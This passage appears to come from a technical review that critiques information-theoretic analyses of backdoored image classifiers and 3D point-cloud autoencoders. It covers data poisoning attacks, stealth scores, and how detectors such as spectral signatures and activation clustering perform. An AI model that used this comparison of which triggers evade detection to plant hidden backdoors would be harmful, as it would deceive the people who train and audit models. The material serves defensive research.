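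The tests of backdoor type gave mixed results. T2 covers 2.25 times the area of T1, and its differences were on average 2.37 times as large for blue and 2.24 times as large for orange. This match may be a coincidence, since entropy is not generally proportional to the share of affected inputs. For example, raising the share in a new state from 10% to 22.5% multiplies the uncertainty about which inputs are affected by only 1.64. T3 and T5, which put a square in opposite classes, gave differences with opposite signs except in the first layer. The authors did not compare the sizes of these differences because the networks depended so heavily on their starting weights. Training with T4, which moves T3's square slightly, did not approach 100% accuracy even after 2,000 passes through the data.

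### Wide layers and larger networks

The number of possible states grows so fast with layer width that no data set can cover them all, and a layer of 100 units already has about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The simulator stores only the states that occur, which saves memory but does not make the sample more informative. With 2,500 inputs per class, the measured entropy cannot exceed log₂ 2,500 = 11.3 bits, however many states the layer could use. If every input produces its own state, which is likely in a wide layer, the entropy is 11.3 bits in both the clean and the backdoored network, and Δ is zero. Even when some inputs share a state, the states that the sample misses bias the estimate.

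A later NIST study, *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* (Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues, 2022), applied state counting to much larger networks. It used image classifiers such as ResNet101 and synthetic traffic-sign images from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. It treated every position in a convolutional layer's grid as a separate observation. For a layer with 64 channels and a 56 × 56 grid, 2,500 images give 7.84 million observations, each in one of 2⁶⁴ possible states.

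In one backdoored ResNet101, clean images of a pedestrian-crossing sign produced 5,366,576 different states in this layer, and images with a colour filter as the trigger produced 3,734,889. The entropy was 33% of its 64-bit maximum for the clean images and 30.6% for the triggered ones. But 7.84 million observations can yield at most 22.9 bits, or 35.8% of that maximum. The value for clean images is close to this limit, so it mostly reflects the sample size.

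The triggered images had lower entropy, which the authors attribute to the filter's narrower range of colours. A clean network might therefore show the same drop, but they did not measure triggered images in a clean network. They also compared one clean and three backdoored networks on clean images and found that certain entropy values occurred only in the backdoored ones. Each network had learned a different set of signs, so the backdoor may not be the cause of this difference.

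Neither comparison produced a detection rate, and Bajcsy and colleagues describe the detectability of backdoors as an open problem. The measurements were also slow and used a lot of memory. Processing 2,500 images at 286 points in ResNet101 took 24 minutes and up to 141 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, a network with 15 to 45 classes would take 6 to 18 hours, far longer than the paper's example time limit of 15 minutes per network.

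*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, describes both NIST studies and still lists reliance on visual inspection as a limitation of the ResNet101 work. It names two main detection strategies, neither of which is state counting. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast but much less effective on large networks. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the networks grew.

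## Mutual information during training on poisoned data

Liu and colleagues tracked the information in a network's last hidden layer while it learned from poisoned images, whereas state counting describes a network after training. By the end of training, the layer retained more information about images with a BadNets patch than about clean images, and almost none about images with a Blend pattern. They combined curves of this information over training into a "stealth score", on which the highly visible BadNets patch appeared to be one of the stealthiest attacks. The curves are informative, but the score is poor evidence that BadNets is hard to detect, because several real detectors find it more easily than attacks with worse scores.

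### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a criterion for summarising data. Given an input X and a label Y, it looks for a representation T that retains little of X but most of what X reveals about Y. Formally, it minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets how much a nat of information about the label is worth. For handwritten digits, a good T would retain which digit the image shows and discard the slant and thickness of the strokes.

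*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) summarises a theory that deep networks generalise well because they compress their inputs in this way. According to the theory, training has a fitting phase, in which T gains information, and then a compression phase, in which T loses information the task does not need. The evidence for the compression phase is mixed. Earlier tests found it in networks with the tanh non-linearity but found only fitting in networks with ReLU. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) tracked a small convolutional network during training on MNIST and found no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary from layer to layer.

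*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains compression more simply, as clustering. As training brings the activations of similar images together, noise in the network makes those images harder to tell apart. The noise is necessary because I(X;T) cannot fluctuate in a deterministic network with strictly monotone non-linearities.

Suppose that half the images in a class give a neuron the value 0, the other half give it the value 4, and the network adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The noisy values of the two groups almost never overlap, so T carries ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information about the image. If the second value is 0.4 instead of 4, T carries only about 0.11 nats. With k equally common and well-separated clusters, the information is ln k.

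Liu and colleagues rely on this link with clustering and do not need the claim that compression causes generalisation. That claim is doubtful, because *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes networks that generalised better when training suppressed tight clustering.

### Two quantities within each class

Liu and colleagues measured I(X;T) and I(T;Y_pred), where Y_pred is the model's prediction, separately for the images of each class. Over the whole poisoned training set, up to 2.27 nats of I(X;T) can reflect which label an image has. Within a class this part disappears, and I(X;T) describes how many kinds of image the layer distinguishes. Measuring each class separately also makes it possible to compare the target class with the other nine, and the clean images in the target class with the triggered ones.

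The bottleneck's second term, I(T;Y), also needs to change. All images in a class have the same label, so I(T;Y) within the class is zero whatever the network has learned. The network's predictions can still vary within the class, so I(T;Y_pred) can be positive.

The authors interpret I(T;Y_pred) as the model's certainty about its predictions. This is questionable, because if a network gives every image in a class the same answer with complete certainty, H(Y_pred) is zero, and so I(T;Y_pred) is zero too.

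Y_pred is probably the whole vector of class scores, since the authors add noise to the output layer before estimating this quantity. Their estimate for a Blend attack at ρ = 10% supports this reading. In that estimate, Y_pred carries 0.3025 nats about B, the presence of the trigger. A single predicted label would carry about 0.19 nats in a network that fits its training labels, because clean and triggered images share label 0. For a single label to reach 0.3025 nats, the network would have to misclassify more than 90% of the clean images in the target class. A vector of scores can reach this value without such errors, since clean and triggered images can both receive label 0 with different scores. I(T;Y_pred) then measures how much the scores vary within a class relative to the noise, rather than certainty.

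### Networks, data and attacks

The authors trained a ResNet-18 as the main network and a VGG16, an older convolutional design, for comparison. They used CIFAR-10 and 40,000 images (4,000 per class) from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In the ResNet, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 after the activations in each residual block, and adapted the first layers to small images to keep test accuracy above 90%. They trained for 120 epochs without data augmentation and estimated mutual information at selected epochs.

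They used the four attacks described earlier (BadNets, Blend, WaNet and the label-consistent attack) and two others, FTrojan and Adap-Blend. FTrojan hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced Adap-Blend in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The attack trains with fainter, partial versions of the Blend pattern and leaves half of the triggered images correctly labelled.

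The poisoning rate was 10% or 1% for attacks that change labels, and 2.5% or 1% for the label-consistent attack (25% or 10% of the target class).

The mutual information estimates come from InfoNCE, a contrastive method that trains an auxiliary network to pick out a given image's T from a set of others. The more reliably this network succeeds, the higher the estimate.

### What happened to the triggered images

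The table describes the triggered images at the end of training for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the higher poisoning rates. The last column comes from t-SNE plots, which arrange high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close.

| Attack | I(X;T) | I(T;Y_pred) | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Higher than for clean images | Close to clean images | Separate, then divides into smaller clusters |
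| Blend | Almost zero | Low throughout | Small, compact and separate |
| WaNet | Falls moderately, stays above Blend | Below clean images | Mixed with clean images at first, then a loose cluster |
| Label-consistent | Below clean images | Slightly below clean images | Scattered at first, then merges with the target class |

For BadNets, I(X;T) rose sharply early in training, while the triggered images formed their own cluster. The authors propose that the network first learns the patch and then the varied content of the images that carry it, which splits the cluster. For Blend, they argue that the pattern covers the whole image and weakens its ordinary features, so the network discards them and keeps only the trigger. WaNet's slight warping weakens these features less, so the network keeps more of the content.

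Their account of the label-consistent attack is harder to follow. They attribute the target class's high I(X;T) early in training to triggered images with diverse content. But this attack puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so the extra variety would have to come from the adversarial perturbations. They also say in one passage that I(X;T) is lower for the triggered images than for clean ones, and in another that merging with the target class increases I(X;T).

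At the lower poisoning rates, mutual information for triggered images fell rapidly to almost zero with Blend and WaNet. With BadNets and the label-consistent attack, I(T;Y_pred) for triggered images declined markedly. For all four attacks tested at these rates, I(X;T) over the whole target class ended up nearly the same as in the other classes. The paper attributes this to the smaller number of triggered images.

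The main patterns were similar on SVHN. They were also similar when the noise was halved to 0.2, although all the values rose. The results for VGG16 differed more. BadNets images were harder to distinguish from clean ones by I(X;T), and I(T;Y_pred) for Blend and WaNet was higher than the authors expected. They suggest that VGG16 relies more on an image's ordinary features, even when a trigger covers the whole image.

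### Original content and the trigger's own contribution

Some of these explanations attribute information to the trigger that it cannot provide. Every image in the triggered group carries the trigger, so its presence does not vary within the group and adds nothing to the group's I(X;T). One suggestion is that WaNet's value stays above Blend's partly because its trigger "remains informative". But WaNet applies the same warp to every image, so any information in that group must come from differences between the underlying images.

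This also means that a backdoor can be strong even when the value is near zero. If a network maps all triggered images to almost the same point, it has discarded their content, but that point may be far from where it maps any clean image.

The comparison between triggered and clean images is also biased towards a higher I(X;T) for the triggered ones. In the label-changing attacks, the triggered images come evenly from all ten original classes, while the clean images in the target class come from one. If T fully retained the original class, this difference alone would contribute ln 10 = 2.303 nats. A higher I(X;T) for BadNets may therefore mean only that the patch leaves most of the image recognisable and the network still represents its content. Clean images drawn equally from all ten classes would have been a better reference. Blend's triggered images come from the same ten classes, yet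 their I(X;T) is near zero. Both attacks add a fixed pattern, so adding a trigger does not in itself determine whether I(X;T) rises or falls.

The formation of a separate BadNets cluster cannot by itself explain the early rise in I(X;T), because a single tight cluster has low I(X;T). Blend images also form a separate cluster early on, but their I(X;T) falls. The relevant difference is how much the representations vary within each cluster, which t-SNE plots do not show reliably because they distort distances and cluster sizes.

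How the groups combine is easier to calculate. Let w be the share of clean images in the target class. Since the image determines B, the mixture identity for entropy has a counterpart here:

I(X;T) = w × I(X;T) for clean images + (1−w) × I(X;T) for triggered images + I(T;B).

At ρ = 10%, w is 0.47 and the last term can be at most 0.692 nats.

Liu and colleagues found that for Blend, the target class had about the same I(X;T) as the other classes. They conclude that the trigger adds nothing specific to the class, but the formula shows that two large effects can cancel. If clean images have 1.3 nats, triggered images have none and the two groups are fully separate, the class has 0.62 (clean images) + 0 (triggered images) + 0.69 (separation) = 1.31 nats. If triggered BadNets images had 1.5 nats and were just as separate, the class would have 2.10 nats and stand out from the others.

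### The stealth score

To calculate the score, Liu and colleagues choose epochs from four stages of training: early learning, transition, compression and convergence. At each one they take three sets of images from class 0, the target class: the clean images, the triggered images and all of them together. For each set they compute the absolute difference from the average of the other nine classes:

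Δ = | value for the set in class 0 − average value for the clean classes |.

They compute these differences for both I(X;T) and I(T;Y_pred), after rescaling the values to between 0 and 1, and average them all to get a score. A lower score means the target class behaves more like the others, which they interpret as greater stealth.

| Setting and attack | Difference in I(X;T) | Difference in I(T;Y_pred) | Score |
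|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 10%** | | | |
| BadNets | 0.3903 | 0.1736 | 0.2820 |
| WaNet | 0.3263 | 0.4727 | 0.3995 |
| Blend | 0.3920 | 0.4956 | 0.4438 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.5333 | 0.4150 | 0.4742 |
| Label-consistent, 25% of class | 0.5930 | 0.4632 | 0.5281 |
| FTrojan | 0.4163 | 0.6833 | 0.5498 |
| **CIFAR-10, 1%** | | | |
| Label-consistent, 10% of class | 0.4178 | 0.5117 | 0.4648 |
| BadNets | 0.4667 | 0.4930 | 0.4799 |
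| WaNet | 0.5179 | 0.5567 | 0.5373 |
| Blend | 0.7111 | 0.3695 | 0.5403 |
| **SVHN, 10%** | | | |
| Label-consistent, 25% of class | 0.4926 | 0.4927 | 0.4926 |
| BadNets | 0.5946 | 0.4690 | 0.5318 |
| WaNet | 0.4883 | 0.6767 | 0.5825 |
| Blend | 0.5173 | 0.7135 | 0.6154 |

BadNets has the lowest score in only one of the three settings, and the label-consistent attack scores lower than it in the other two. The paper notes that the label-consistent attack's different poisoning rate complicates the comparison. This is a fair caution on SVHN, where ρ was 2.5% for that attack and 10% for the rest. The caution is weak in the 1% setting, because ρ was the same for every attack and triggered images made up a similar share of the target class, about 9% to 10%.

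BadNets still scores lower than Blend and WaNet in all three settings, but the large gap on CIFAR-10 at 10% comes from I(T;Y_pred), whose interpretation is less certain. BadNets and Blend have almost the same I(X;T) difference there, although one attack's triggered images retain more information than clean ones and the other's retain almost none. The score does not distinguish these cases because it uses absolute differences. On SVHN, BadNets has the largest I(X;T) difference of the four attacks.

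The rescaling is another difficulty, because a gap of 0.6 nats becomes 0.2 if the values in an experiment span 3 nats, and 0.5 if they span 1.2. The definition doesn't specify whether the minimum and maximum come from one attack or from all of them, so comparisons between attacks or data sets may partly reflect the choice of range. The published scores also have no error bars.

Classes also differ from one another in a clean network, but the authors give no score for an ordinary class. They could have treated each of the nine untargeted classes as the target and calculated its difference from the others. Without these scores for comparison, it is unclear whether 0.28 is unusually small or 0.55 is large.

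More importantly, a defender could not compute the score, because two of its three sets require knowing which images carry the trigger. A defender monitoring training could measure only the whole class. By the end of training, I(X;T) for the whole class showed almost no sign of Blend at 10%, or of any of the four attacks at the lower rates. Yet the scores of BadNets, Blend and WaNet were all worse at 1% than at 10%. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring mutual information during training to find anomalies, but did not test it as a detector.

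### Checks on the estimates

In a check using Blend on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 10%, the estimator gave results close to known values or limits. Its estimate of I(X;B) was 0.3208 nats, about 1.3% below the upper limit of 0.3251, and its estimate of I(B;Y) was 0.1929 nats, about 0.4% below the exact value of 0.1936.

They also applied Fano's inequality, which gives the least information that a classifier with a certain error rate must have about the label. With ten labels, a label entropy of 2.266 nats and an error rate of 20%, it gives

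2.266 − 0.500 − 0.2 × ln 9 = 1.326 nats.

Here 0.500 is the entropy of whether the prediction is wrong. The estimate of I(X;Y_pred), about 1.9 nats, is above the minimum of 1.326. It also stayed below I(X;T) throughout training, as it must if the prediction depends on the image only through T. But both tests are weak, because any value above 1.326 passes the first, and estimates that are all too low by the same proportion pass the second.

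The accuracy on small quantities may not carry over to I(X;T). To estimate I(X;B), the auxiliary network only has to detect one fixed pattern. To estimate I(X;T), it has to match individual images with noisy vectors of 512 activations. If all 5,000 clean images of a CIFAR-10 class remained distinguishable, the information over those images would be ln 5,000 = 8.5 nats. However, a contrastive estimate cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of alternatives, which is about 6.2 nats for the 512 alternatives used in the paper.

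InfoNCE also estimates only a lower bound, so a value near zero can mean either that T retains little information or that the auxiliary network failed to find it. At a poisoning rate of 1%, CIFAR-10 supplies only 500 triggered training images, fewer than the 512 alternatives. The collapse of WaNet at that rate therefore needs more support than the collapse of Blend at 10%, which has 5,000 triggered images. A more relevant check would use artificial activations known to carry several nats of information about the images.

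### The score and actual detectors

Liu and colleagues compared the score with three measures of visual similarity between the original and the triggered image, but did not run any backdoor detector against the attacks they scored. They infer a trade-off between visual stealth and stealth inside the model, because the almost invisible FTrojan had the worst score and the easily visible BadNets had the best.

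Six attacks are a small sample for such a claim, and WaNet and Blend do not fit it. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for smaller pixel changes, of 31.5 for WaNet and 21.0 for Blend. WaNet is thus less visible by this measure and also has the better stealth score in all three settings.

Qi and colleagues ran a more direct test with four detectors that look for separate clusters of activations in each class of the training set. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images each detector removed on CIFAR-10, next to the stealth scores at 10%. A higher silhouette score means that the clean and poisoned activations separate more clearly.

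| Attack | Stealth score | Spectral Signature | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2820 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.474 |
| Blend | 0.4438 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.261 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.4742 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.107 |
| Label-consistent | 0.5281 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 0.396 |

For BadNets, Blend and Adap-Blend, the order is the reverse of what the stealth score suggests. BadNets has the best score, but its activations are the most clearly separated and all four detectors remove nearly all of its images. This agrees with the t-SNE plots of Liu and colleagues, in which BadNets images remain a distinct cluster, but is hard to reconcile with their description of the attack as seamlessly integrated into the model.

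The experiments differ in that Qi and colleagues used ResNet-20 without injected noise and only 150 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the training set. A direct test would compute the score and the detection rates on the same networks. But the low poisoning rate probably does not explain why BadNets was so easy to find. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, another detector found every BadNets image at five poisoning rates from 0.3% to 5%, with false-positive rates of at most 3.3%. The detector trains a model on additional clean images with random labels, which disrupts what the model learns about ordinary features but leaves the link between trigger and target class intact. It then flags the images whose given labels the model still predicts.

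Some evidence supports the broader idea that an invisible trigger can be conspicuous inside a network. The same paper reports that invisible attacks can stand out more in the activations than BadNets or Blend, and conjectures that a small change in the pixels needs a stronger internal feature to redirect the prediction. In its CIFAR-10 tests at a 5% poisoning rate, the average attack success rate after four pruning defences was 33.9% for BadNets and 2.6% for WaNet. After five fine-tuning defences, it was 29.8% and 1.6%. However, these results concern the removal of a known backdoor, and they do not match the score's ranking. Blend survived both kinds of defence better than BadNets, with an average success rate of 39.7% after pruning and 62.0% after fine-tuning.

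## Information in a backdoored 3D reconstruction model

Liu and colleagues studied classifiers, which reduce each image to a label. A 3D reconstruction model outputs a whole shape, so traces of the original object can remain in the output after an attack. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Information Blackhole* that these traces come from information about the original shape that interferes with the attacker's target in the latent space. Their penalty, designed to remove this interference, usually brought the output closer to the target. But they did not estimate mutual information from data, and their results also fit a simpler explanation, that triggered inputs collapse towards a single point.

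### What the model does and what the attacker wants

A point cloud is an unordered list of 3D coordinates on the surface of an object, like the output of a laser scanner. The main network in the study was FoldingNet, an autoencoder for point clouds. As Yang, Feng and colleagues (2017) describe in *FoldingNet*, its encoder turns 2,048 points into a code Z of 512 numbers. Its decoder uses the code to bend a flat square grid of 2,025 points twice so that it resembles the object.

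The error measure is the Chamfer distance, which is based on the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, calculated in both directions. FoldingNet's original version uses the larger of the two averages.

A backdoored autoencoder reconstructs clean shapes normally but turns triggered ones into a shape the attacker chose, such as a computer monitor. An output can be more or less like a monitor, so Yang and colleagues report two average distances instead of an attack success rate: the distance between clean shapes and their reconstructions (the clean error), and the distance between the outputs for triggered shapes and the target (the target distance).

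### Source and target in one latent space

Let X be the source shape before the trigger, C its class and Y the target shape. The paper's two main quantities are the source information I(Z;X) and the target information I(Z;Y), both for triggered inputs. It models the code of a triggered input as a sum:

Z* = Z_target + a_C + ε.

Z_target is the code from which the decoder best rebuilds the target, a_C is an offset that depends on the source class and represents the interference, and ε is random noise. A triggered chair and a triggered bathtub should both be reconstructed as a monitor, but their codes differ, and the decoder may rebuild part of the chair or the bathtub.

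The title refers to the no-hair theorem in physics, according to which a black hole's observable state does not depend on the details of what fell in. An "information blackhole" is a latent representation with the offset removed, Z = Z_target + ε, so nothing in it depends on the source class. The objective is I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X), an information bottleneck for triggered inputs.

The motivating example is a trigger that deforms the whole shape. As the deformation grew stronger, the output changed from the original object to the target. The authors see this as a competition between the trigger and the source geometry. But the encoder may have trouble detecting a weak deformation, in which case the network treats the input as clean.

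### What the theorems establish

The theorems assume this additive model. Lemma 1 multiplies the offset by a number t and compares the resulting distribution of codes with a reference, a normal distribution centred on the target's mean code. The KL divergence is zero when t = 0 and the reference has the right variance. For any other t, the codes form a mixture of normal distributions with different centres, which is not normal, so the divergence is positive. Matching the reference perfectly therefore removes the offset, provided that the model is correct.

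Under Theorem 1, removing the offset increases I(Z;Y) because the offset is independent of the target and acts as extra noise. In one dimension, if the target code and the noise each have variance 1, the code carries ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats about the target. Adding an independent normal offset with variance 2 reduces this to ½ ln(4/3) = 0.144 nats. The companion result, that removing the offset lowers I(Z;X), is nearly true by definition, since a_C is the only part of the model that depends on the source class. Together, the two results give the improvement in the overall objective.

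The theorems fit the experiments poorly. Each experiment uses one fixed target shape, and a constant has no uncertainty for Z to reduce, so I(Z;Y) is zero with or without the offset. The theoretical model avoids this by letting Y vary slightly around the chosen shape. But the encoder receives only the triggered input, so if the attacker draws these variations independently of the source shape, the code cannot contain any information about them. Theorem 1 requires a target that varies with the individual source shape but not with its class, which none of the experiments has.

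A different difficulty with I(Z;X) is that packing the codes more tightly reduces it only if there is noise. Liu and colleagues added noise to their network, but here the noise exists only in the model.

The gain in target information also has a lower bound, which grows with the variance of the target code. Yang and colleagues connect this bound to the larger improvement they found for the deformation trigger, whose codes were more widely spread. The bound supports that comparison only if the source offsets are the same for each trigger. This condition probably fails, because Yang and colleagues also say that the deformation trigger preserves more of the source geometry.

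### Matching the pooled codes

Lemma 4 connects source information to a penalty. Let R be the normal reference distribution. For any code z and source x,

ln [p(z|x)/r(z)] = ln [p(z|x)/p(z)] + ln [p(z)/r(z)],

and averaging over both gives

average of D(P(Z|X)‖R) = I(Z;X) + D(P(Z)‖R).

Reducing the left side to zero would remove all source information. But the training penalty, adaptive Gaussian matching, acts on the pooled codes of the triggered inputs, so it corresponds only to the last term.

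This gap is well known from other autoencoders. Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues (2017) introduced the same kind of penalty in *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* and explained that it drops the mutual information term, so the codes of different inputs can stay far apart. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) even rewarded high mutual information in *InfoVAE* while matching the pooled codes to a reference distribution.

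The penalty discourages separate clusters, which is the form of source information that the additive model assumes, but it does not rule out other forms. Suppose two equally common classes share a latent coordinate, with one class filling the left half of a normal distribution and the other the right half. The pooled distribution is exactly normal, so the penalty is zero, yet the coordinate identifies the class without error and carries ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information about it.

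The method's only estimator is an empirical maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two samples using the similarities within and between them. It compares the triggered codes with random normal vectors, after subtracting each sample's mean and adjusting the random vectors to match the codes' average spread. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a random batch of 32 contains about three triggered shapes, which is a very small sample for a distribution in 512 dimensions.

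Another problem with the published formula is that, taken literally, the penalty would give training almost no signal in 512 dimensions. The formula gives two vectors a similarity of exp(−distance²/2σ²), where σ is normally at most twice the codes' average spread s. The squared distance between two independent codes is typically 2 × 512 × s² = 1,024s², so their similarity is at most e⁻¹²⁸, or about 10⁻⁵⁶. A large minimum for σ would solve this. The formula includes a minimum, but the paper does not give its value. The penalty evidently had some effect in practice, because giving it too much weight worsened clean reconstruction.

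### Results on three data sets

The data sets were ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart, which contain 10, 40 and 16 object categories. PointBA-I adds a small ball of points, IRBA deforms the shape smoothly, and iBA uses another autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction as the triggered input. The target was a monitor for the two ModelNet sets and an earphone for ShapeNetPart. The table gives Chamfer distances in thousandths, first without the penalty and then with it.

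| Data set | Trigger | Clean error | Target distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 | PointBA-I | 5.4 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 1.3 |
| ModelNet10 | IRBA | 5.8 / 6.5 | 4.4 / 3.4 |
| ModelNet10 | iBA | 5.8 / 5.7 | 2.2 / 1.9 |
| ModelNet40 | PointBA-I | 4.9 / 4.7 | 1.1 / 0.9 |
| ModelNet40 | IRBA | 5.7 / 5.8 | 5.9 / 5.1 |
| ModelNet40 | iBA | 5.0 / 5.1 | 1.4 / 1.0 |
| ShapeNetPart | PointBA-I | 4.2 / 4.4 | 1.6 / 1.4 |
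| ShapeNetPart | IRBA | 5.9 / 6.5 | 22.1 / 13.8 |
| ShapeNetPart | iBA | 4.9 / 5.2 | 4.7 / 2.3 |

The target distance fell in all nine settings, and a second measure, the sliced Wasserstein distance, fell in eight of them. The clean error rose in seven of the nine settings, by up to 15%, although the authors say that clean reconstruction does not suffer.

They also tried five other targets on ModelNet10, including an airplane and a bag. With FoldingNet, the target distance fell in 21 of the 24 combinations of data set, trigger and target, stayed the same in one and rose in two. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly convincing, even without repeated runs or error bars, but the size of any single improvement is much less certain. With PointBA-I and no penalty, the clean error was between 5.4 and 5.7 for five of the six targets but 8.4 for the airplane, which suggests that some training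 runs go badly for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

With PointDiffusion, a different architecture that rebuilds the shape by removing noise step by step, the target distance fell from 10.3 to 8.8 for IRBA and from 3.5 to 2.9 for iBA. For PointBA-I it stayed at 0.93.

On ModelNet10, the adaptive reference had a clear advantage over simpler penalties only for IRBA, where its target distance was 3.4 and theirs ranged from 4.2 to 5.3. Fixing both the mean and variance of the reference worked better for PointBA-I, with a clean error of 5.2 and a target distance of 1.2. Fixing only the mean was slightly better for iBA, with a clean error of 5.5 and a target distance of 1.8.

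### Less source information, or collapse onto a point?

The evidence for the mechanism comes from t-SNE plots and a rank correlation. In the plots, triggered codes formed groups by source class without the penalty, but formed a more compact cluster with weaker groups when it was applied. Yang and colleagues also measured the distances between the centres of all pairs of classes, for clean and for triggered codes, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The correlation was lower with the penalty in most of the nine settings, so the triggered codes usually kept less of the class arrangement seen in clean codes.

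However, this correlation does not measure source information. If the triggered classes swapped places but stayed well separated, the correlation could fall to zero even though every class could still be identified from the code. It can also stay high when the classes overlap almost completely, as long as their centres keep the same order. For IRBA on ModelNet10, the correlation hardly changed, although the target distance fell by 23%. The authors suggest that the penalty removed finer details in that case. This is possible but untested.

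A simpler account is that the encoder learns to map every triggered input to nearly the same code, which the decoder turns into the target. Other models behave this way without a penalty on the latent distribution. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) planted 32 backdoors in the text encoder of an image generator, and a t-SNE plot of ten of them showed the encodings of triggered prompts clustering with those of their targets. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) backdoored image autoencoders, which produced a fixed target image from triggered inputs with almost no error. They trained on every image and a triggered copy of it, so the weaker attacks on point clouds may partly reflect a lower poisoning rate.

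For one fixed target, the two accounts are nearly the same, because Z_target is a constant and the ideal code Z_target + ε is a single point blurred by noise. A more compact cluster therefore cannot show that the network has separated target information from source information. The penalized networks had also not collapsed completely. The target distance for IRBA on ShapeNetPart was 13.8, which means that many outputs were still far from the earphone.

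A target that depends on the source could distinguish between the accounts. Salem and colleagues also trained autoencoders to output the inverse of each triggered image, with mean squared errors of 0.003 to 0.011. A single point cannot encode thousands of different inverses, so these networks must have kept source information. The attack depended on that information, so source information is harmful only when the target does not depend on the source.

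Predicting the source class from the triggered codes would be a more direct check. Yang, Feng and colleagues did this for clean codes with a linear classifier and reached 88.4% accuracy on ModelNet40. If the 40 classes were equally common, Fano's inequality would imply at least 2.9 nats of class information, out of a maximum of ln 40 = 3.7. The same test on triggered codes, with and without the penalty, would show whether class information falls. A penalty that only pulls triggered codes towards their average would be another useful control. If it worked equally well, compactness would explain the gains, and the normal shape of the reference would be irrelevant.

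### What a shape reveals that a label hides

*STONE* (2025) attacked classifiers of 3D point clouds and reports attack success rates of up to 100%. If all inputs with a given trigger receive the same label, that label carries no information about the original object. The attack success rate could therefore be 100% even if the classifier's latent representation kept a complete description of the original object, such as a chair.

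The decoder computes the output from the code Z alone, so chair legs on a reconstructed monitor are direct evidence that the code retained some information about the chair. Yang and colleagues show such outputs from networks trained without the penalty. But an accurate reconstruction of the monitor does not prove that the code lost this information, because the decoder may not use it.

Averaging the distances hides much of this advantage. Suppose a successful output has a target distance of 2 and a complete failure has a distance of 100. The fall from 22.1 to 13.8 for IRBA on ShapeNetPart could then mean that every output was either right or entirely wrong, and the failure rate dropped from 21% to 12%. It could also mean that nearly all outputs were partly wrong and became somewhat better. The first pattern would suggest that the encoder sometimes misses the trigger, while only the second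 would suggest that source and target mix in the latent space. Each shape's distances to the target and to the original object would distinguish the two patterns.

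## Estimating entropy and divergence from finite samples

Almost all the entropies and divergences in the experiments above are estimates from a finite set of images. For a single neuron, a few thousand images usually give a good estimate. For a layer of several hundred neurons, no general-purpose method is reliable, and the error can be much larger than the effect of a trigger. The error also depends on the number of images, so it is risky to compare an estimate from many clean images with one from a few triggered images.

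### Bias and variance

Suppose an experimenter draws many samples of N images and estimates the entropy from each. The bias is the average of these estimates minus the true entropy. The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

In practice, an analyst has only one sample. Splitting or resampling it gives a reasonable idea of an estimator's variance but very little information about its bias. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) illustrates this problem with 500 equally likely cells. At each sample size from 10 to 1,000, estimates from different samples agreed closely but were too low, and they approached the true value slowly as the sample size increased.

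### Histograms and the Miller-Madow correction

The simplest estimator divides the range of the data into K cells, computes the share p̂ of the samples in each cell, and puts these shares into the entropy formula. This is the plug-in estimate. It is too low on average, and a short calculation shows why. For any sample,

−Σ p̂ ln p̂ = −Σ p̂ ln p − D(p̂‖p).

The shares p̂ average to the true probabilities p, so the first term on the right averages to the true entropy. KL divergence is never negative, so the second term can only lower the estimate. When every cell contains many samples, the bias is about −(K−1)/(2N). The Miller-Madow correction adds (K−1)/(2N) to the estimate, usually with the number of occupied cells as K.

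For one neuron with 50 bins and 5,000 images, the bias is only −49/10,000 ≈ −0.005 nats. Adding the logarithm of the bin width converts the binned entropy into a differential entropy, assuming the density is roughly flat within each bin.

The method fails quickly in several dimensions. On the five-dimensional grid of Chacón and Najafirad, with 50 bins per dimension, a histogram would have 312.5 million cells and allow an entropy of up to 19.6 nats. But the plug-in estimate from 5,000 samples can never exceed ln 5,000 = 8.5 nats. Sample size limited the state counts of Bajcsy and colleagues in the same way. If the true distribution were uniform over the grid, the chance that at least two of the 5,000 samples shared a cell would be only about 4%. Nearly every set of 5,000 samples would therefore give an estimate of exactly ln 5,000, with almost no variance and a bias of −11 nats. Chacón and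 Najafirad avoided this limit by evaluating a fitted copula on the grid instead of counting samples in it.

The Miller-Madow correction barely helps here. It adds 0.5 nats if the formula counts only the 5,000 occupied cells, but would add 31,250 nats, about 1,600 times the maximum possible entropy, if it counted all 312.5 million. The jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn and extrapolates, does little better, since Paninski showed that it adds only about one nat when samples are very scarce.

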